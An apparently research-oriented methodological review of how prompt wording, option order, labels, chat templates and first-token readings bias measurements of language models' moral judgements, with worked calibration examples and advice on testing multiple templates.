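In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule and created up to three variations of each, changing details that can matter morally. One variation spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker.

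Across 22 models, most variations made the rule-breaking option 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of similar size, but people responded most to close relationships (12 points) and least to explicit benefits (8 points), while most models responded most to explicit benefits. Because these variations change the situation itself, the resulting shifts aren't measurement errors.

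Sauter and Schirmer averaged 60 replies per dilemma, using three forms of the question, two orders of the options and ten repetitions of each combination, to keep irrelevant details of the prompt from determining the result. Averaging reduces this problem but can also hide it, because the whole shift may come from one form of the question.

### Option order and labels

Models often favour a particular label or position. In multiple-choice questions, Zheng and colleagues trace this bias mainly to the label tokens, according to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023). The labels also affect when an answer appears to settle, as the Roman numerals did in Qwen.

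Swapping the options makes it possible to separate the bias from the preference. Suppose that the logit difference between A and B is d₁ when "tell the truth" is option A, and d₂ when it is option B. If the preference and the bias simply add up, then

preference for telling the truth = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

bias towards A = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

With d₁ = +3 and d₂ = +1, the model answers A both times. It has a preference of 1 logit for telling the truth and a bias of 2 logits towards A. Either prompt alone would give a confident but misleading measurement.

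Two orderings of the options aren't enough when there are more than two options. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), a study of whether models act on their own moral judgements, uses eight orderings for one of its readings.

### Common words and contextual calibration

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) describes three biases in GPT-3 when the prompt contains worked examples. The model favours labels that appear often in the examples, labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. In a task with 14 equally common topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Reordering four examples could change accuracy on a sentiment task from 54.3% to 93.4%.

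Their correction, contextual calibration, estimates the bias by replacing the text to be judged with something empty, such as "N/A". For one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% on this input, although neither label should have had an advantage. The method divides each label's probability by its probability on the empty input:

corrected score(label) = p(label | text) / p(label | "N/A")

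If the model gives a review probabilities of 0.55 for "Positive" and 0.45 for "Negative", the corrected scores are 0.89 and 1.18. Rescaled to sum to one, they are 0.43 and 0.57, so the answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative". The method subtracts 0.48 from the logit difference between "Positive" and "Negative" on every text. One could also apply this correction at each layer, using the logit lens's output for the empty prompt at that layer.

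The method works only if the empty input is neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives a counterexample from a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. When both the question and the sentence are replaced with "N/A", the model tends to say they match, possibly because the two strings are identical. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) uses random words from the task's own texts instead of an empty input.

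Neither solution transfers easily to moral dilemmas. Asking whether "N/A" is justified may favour "No" because there is nothing to justify, and random words from the dilemmas would include many about killing and betrayal. For longer answers, *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that correcting only the first token of a label overlooks the influence of the rest.

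### Yes/no polarity

Both versions in Konrad and colleagues' study end with the same question, so a constant preference for "Yes" cancels out of the framing shift. The shift could still reflect a preference for "Yes" that changes with the framing, since a sympathetic story might make the model more agreeable in general. A reversed question would test this, but the study doesn't include one.

Here is an invented example, with each score again the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No":

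| Question | Sympathetic version | Condemning version | Framing shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are these actions justified?" | +4 | −2 | +6 |
| "Are these actions unjustified?" | +1 | +3 | −2 |
| Support for the actions | +1.5 | −2.5 | +4 |
| Bias towards "Yes" | +2.5 | +0.5 | +2 |

The last two rows use the same formulas as for swapped options. A third of the six-logit shift on the first question comes from a stronger tendency to say "Yes". If that tendency accounted for the whole shift, both questions would shift by +6.

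*Decoded but Unused* provides some evidence against that extreme. The researchers wrote pleasant and unpleasant descriptions of things like food and weather, and followed each with the same moral question. At layer 25, the difference between the two had almost no alignment with the Yes–No direction (−0.007). So a positive tone alone doesn't seem to produce the effect, although this test measured alignment, not the model's answers.

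The alignment in moral stories also depends heavily on the answer words. It peaks at 0.31 for "Yes" and "No" but only at 0.07 for "justified" and "unjustified", the words closest to the question. Unrelated pairs such as "north" and "south" reach up to 0.05. The pathway therefore seems to depend mainly on the expected form of the answer, whereas Konrad and colleagues describe it as ending in evaluative meaning in general.

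A better design varies the style of moral reasoning and the judgement independently. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) combines two styles with positive and negative judgements, which gives four kinds of text. In three tuned models, it finds one direction for style and another for judgement, with almost no correlation between them. If every text about rules had also ended in disapproval, the paper could not have separated the two directions.

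### Chat templates and the position of the reading

A chat template is the set of markers that shows a tuned model where each message begins and ends. Without it, the model may continue the user's text instead of replying. A pretrained model hasn't learned to use these markers, so if each version gets its usual format, the two differ in prompt as well as training. Using plain text for both keeps the prompt constant but gives the tuned model an unfamiliar format.

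*Principled Under Pressure* uses plain text for one of its comparisons. It treats the model as not engaging with the options if the option letters have a combined probability below 0.5. This check would also help interpret the pretrained Gemma's flat scores. Konrad and colleagues used the same prompts for all models and don't mention a chat template.

The token position at which a model is measured matters even when the prompt stays the same. *Principled Under Pressure* obtains a model's judgement by asking what a third person should do and letting the model reason before it answers, but takes the model's own action from the first token it generates. A difference between the two might mean that the model doesn't act on its judgement, or only that it answers differently after reasoning. Having the model also reason before it acts would separate these explanations. The study lists the position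 of every measurement to show what each comparison keeps constant.

### First-token probabilities and written answers

For chat models, the first token can be a poor guide to the answer. Suppose the first token is "I" with probability 0.90, "A" with 0.02 and "B" with 0.01. Comparing only the letters makes A twice as probable as B, but the model may still write "I would choose B" or "I can't make this decision for you".

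*My Answer is C* (2024) concludes that, on multiple-choice questions, first-token readings "heavily" misrepresent the written answers of instruction-tuned models. First-token readings are also more sensitive to prompt format and more biased towards particular options. The problem is likely to be worse on sensitive topics, including many moral dilemmas, where models may refuse to answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) finds that written answers also generally score better than first-token readings on MMLU.

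Zhao, Wallace and colleagues worked with an older model, GPT-3, and corrected only the first token of longer answers because, in their tasks, the rest of the output was almost fixed once that token was chosen. This assumption is less safe for a model that has learned to begin with an introduction or a refusal.

Written answers can also introduce error, because researchers have to classify them, usually with another model, and because reasoning may change the tested model's verdict before it states it. They are still a better measure of what a user would read than the first token is. The first token is useful for following the computation through the layers, as long as it predicts the written verdict.

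### Does the prompt change processing or production?

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, argue that instructions mainly affect how a model produces its answer and have little effect on how it processes the text it is judging. They tested Llama, OLMo and Qwen models on five yes/no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or contains a stereotype. They put the instruction before the text, put it after the text, or replaced it with four worked examples.

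The researchers trained probes to recover the correct judgement from the tokens of the text and, separately, from the tokens of the answer. Across the three prompts, probe accuracy varied by at most 0.7 percentage points in either direction on the text tokens and 2.2 on the answer tokens. Accuracy on the answer tokens correlated with the model's performance (0.62), but accuracy on the text tokens did not (−0.15).

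The probes worked almost equally well on the text's tokens whether the instruction came before or after the text. This stability is good evidence because this kind of transformer processes tokens from left to right, so an instruction placed after the text can't affect the text's tokens.

The answer tokens give weaker evidence because the model is already writing its answer there, as in Assefa and Cho's readings. In line with this, the probes agreed with the model's answers most in the early layers, where a vector still mostly reflects its own token.

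Waldis and colleagues also blocked attention to the instruction. Blocking it only for the text's tokens lowered accuracy by 4 points, while blocking it for all later tokens lowered accuracy by 58 points, from about 66% to about 8%. Random answers of "yes" or "no" would have been right about half the time, so the model must mostly have stopped giving valid answers. The large drop therefore shows that the model needs the instruction to answer in the right form, but not how much the instruction affects the judgement.

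Another test fits their argument better. When the instruction swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", accuracy fell by up to 20.9 points, but the probe results changed little at either place. The models still seemed to have the information needed for the judgement but often failed to express it with the reversed labels.

For moral dilemmas, the argument applies to changes in the question, the labels or the order of instruction and text. It doesn't apply to Konrad and colleagues' framings, which change the story itself and so must change how the model processes it. The tasks also had correct answers, and the instruction may influence the judgement more in a dilemma.

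### Steering vectors from different prompts

Steering vectors also depend on the prompts used to build them. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat using seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five examples or the answer itself. Braun then tested all the vectors on the same standard prompts.

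For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between vectors from different prompts ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors had similar average effects, though, and no kind of prompt was consistently best. Part of the difference between the vectors arises because Braun records them at the answer token when the prompt includes the answer, and otherwise at the token before it.

Vectors can point in very different directions and still have the same average effect if they share a small component that produces it. Suppose only one direction affects the behaviour, and two vectors of equal length each have a cosine similarity of 0.26 with it. If their other components are unrelated, their similarity to each other is 0.26², or about 0.07, but they affect the behaviour equally. A low similarity between two vectors therefore doesn't prove that they represent different behaviours.

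The similar averages also hide differences between individual questions. Steering moved the answers to about a third of the test questions in the wrong direction. The prompt types mostly agreed on which behaviours were easy to steer, but they agreed much less on which questions would respond, and some pairs of prompt types were negatively correlated.

### Testing several prompts

Researchers should choose their templates before they see any results, so that they can't pick the one with the largest effect. For a yes/no dilemma, three wordings of the question, each in a normal and a reversed form, and each form with either "Yes" or "No" mentioned first, give 12 templates. With 100 dilemmas in three framings, that makes 3,600 prompts. Konrad and colleagues scored 300 prompts in three to five minutes on one graphics processor, so at that rate the whole set would take at most an hour.

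The next step is to convert every score so that a positive value always favors the same action, and to calculate the effect separately for each template. The relevant spread is that of the effects, not the raw scores, because one template may raise every score by 10 logits and leave the difference between the framings unchanged.

An average framing effect can come from templates that agree closely or from templates that differ widely. Shifts of 3.8, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.2 average 4, and so do shifts of 9, 8, −2 and 1, but only the first set supports a general claim about framing. Besides the average, a paper should report the range, the number of templates with the opposite sign, and the share of dilemmas where the preferred answer changed. Testing 100 dilemmas with 12 templates doesn't produce 1,200 independent cases, so confidence intervals should treat each dilemma as one unit.

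Internal readings also need to be repeated with different templates. If the framings separate at layer 21 with one template and layer 28 with another, researchers should report a range of layers. A steering vector should work on templates they didn't use to build it, including reversed questions.

Researchers should let the model write full answers to a random sample of the prompts and compare the verdicts with the first-token scores. They should count refusals and answers that take no side as separate outcomes. For each framing, they should also count the prompts where "Yes" and "No" together have little probability, because a condemning story may cause more refusals than a sympathetic one. If the first-token score changes with the framing but the written verdict stays the same, the framing has changed how the reply begins but not which side the model takes.
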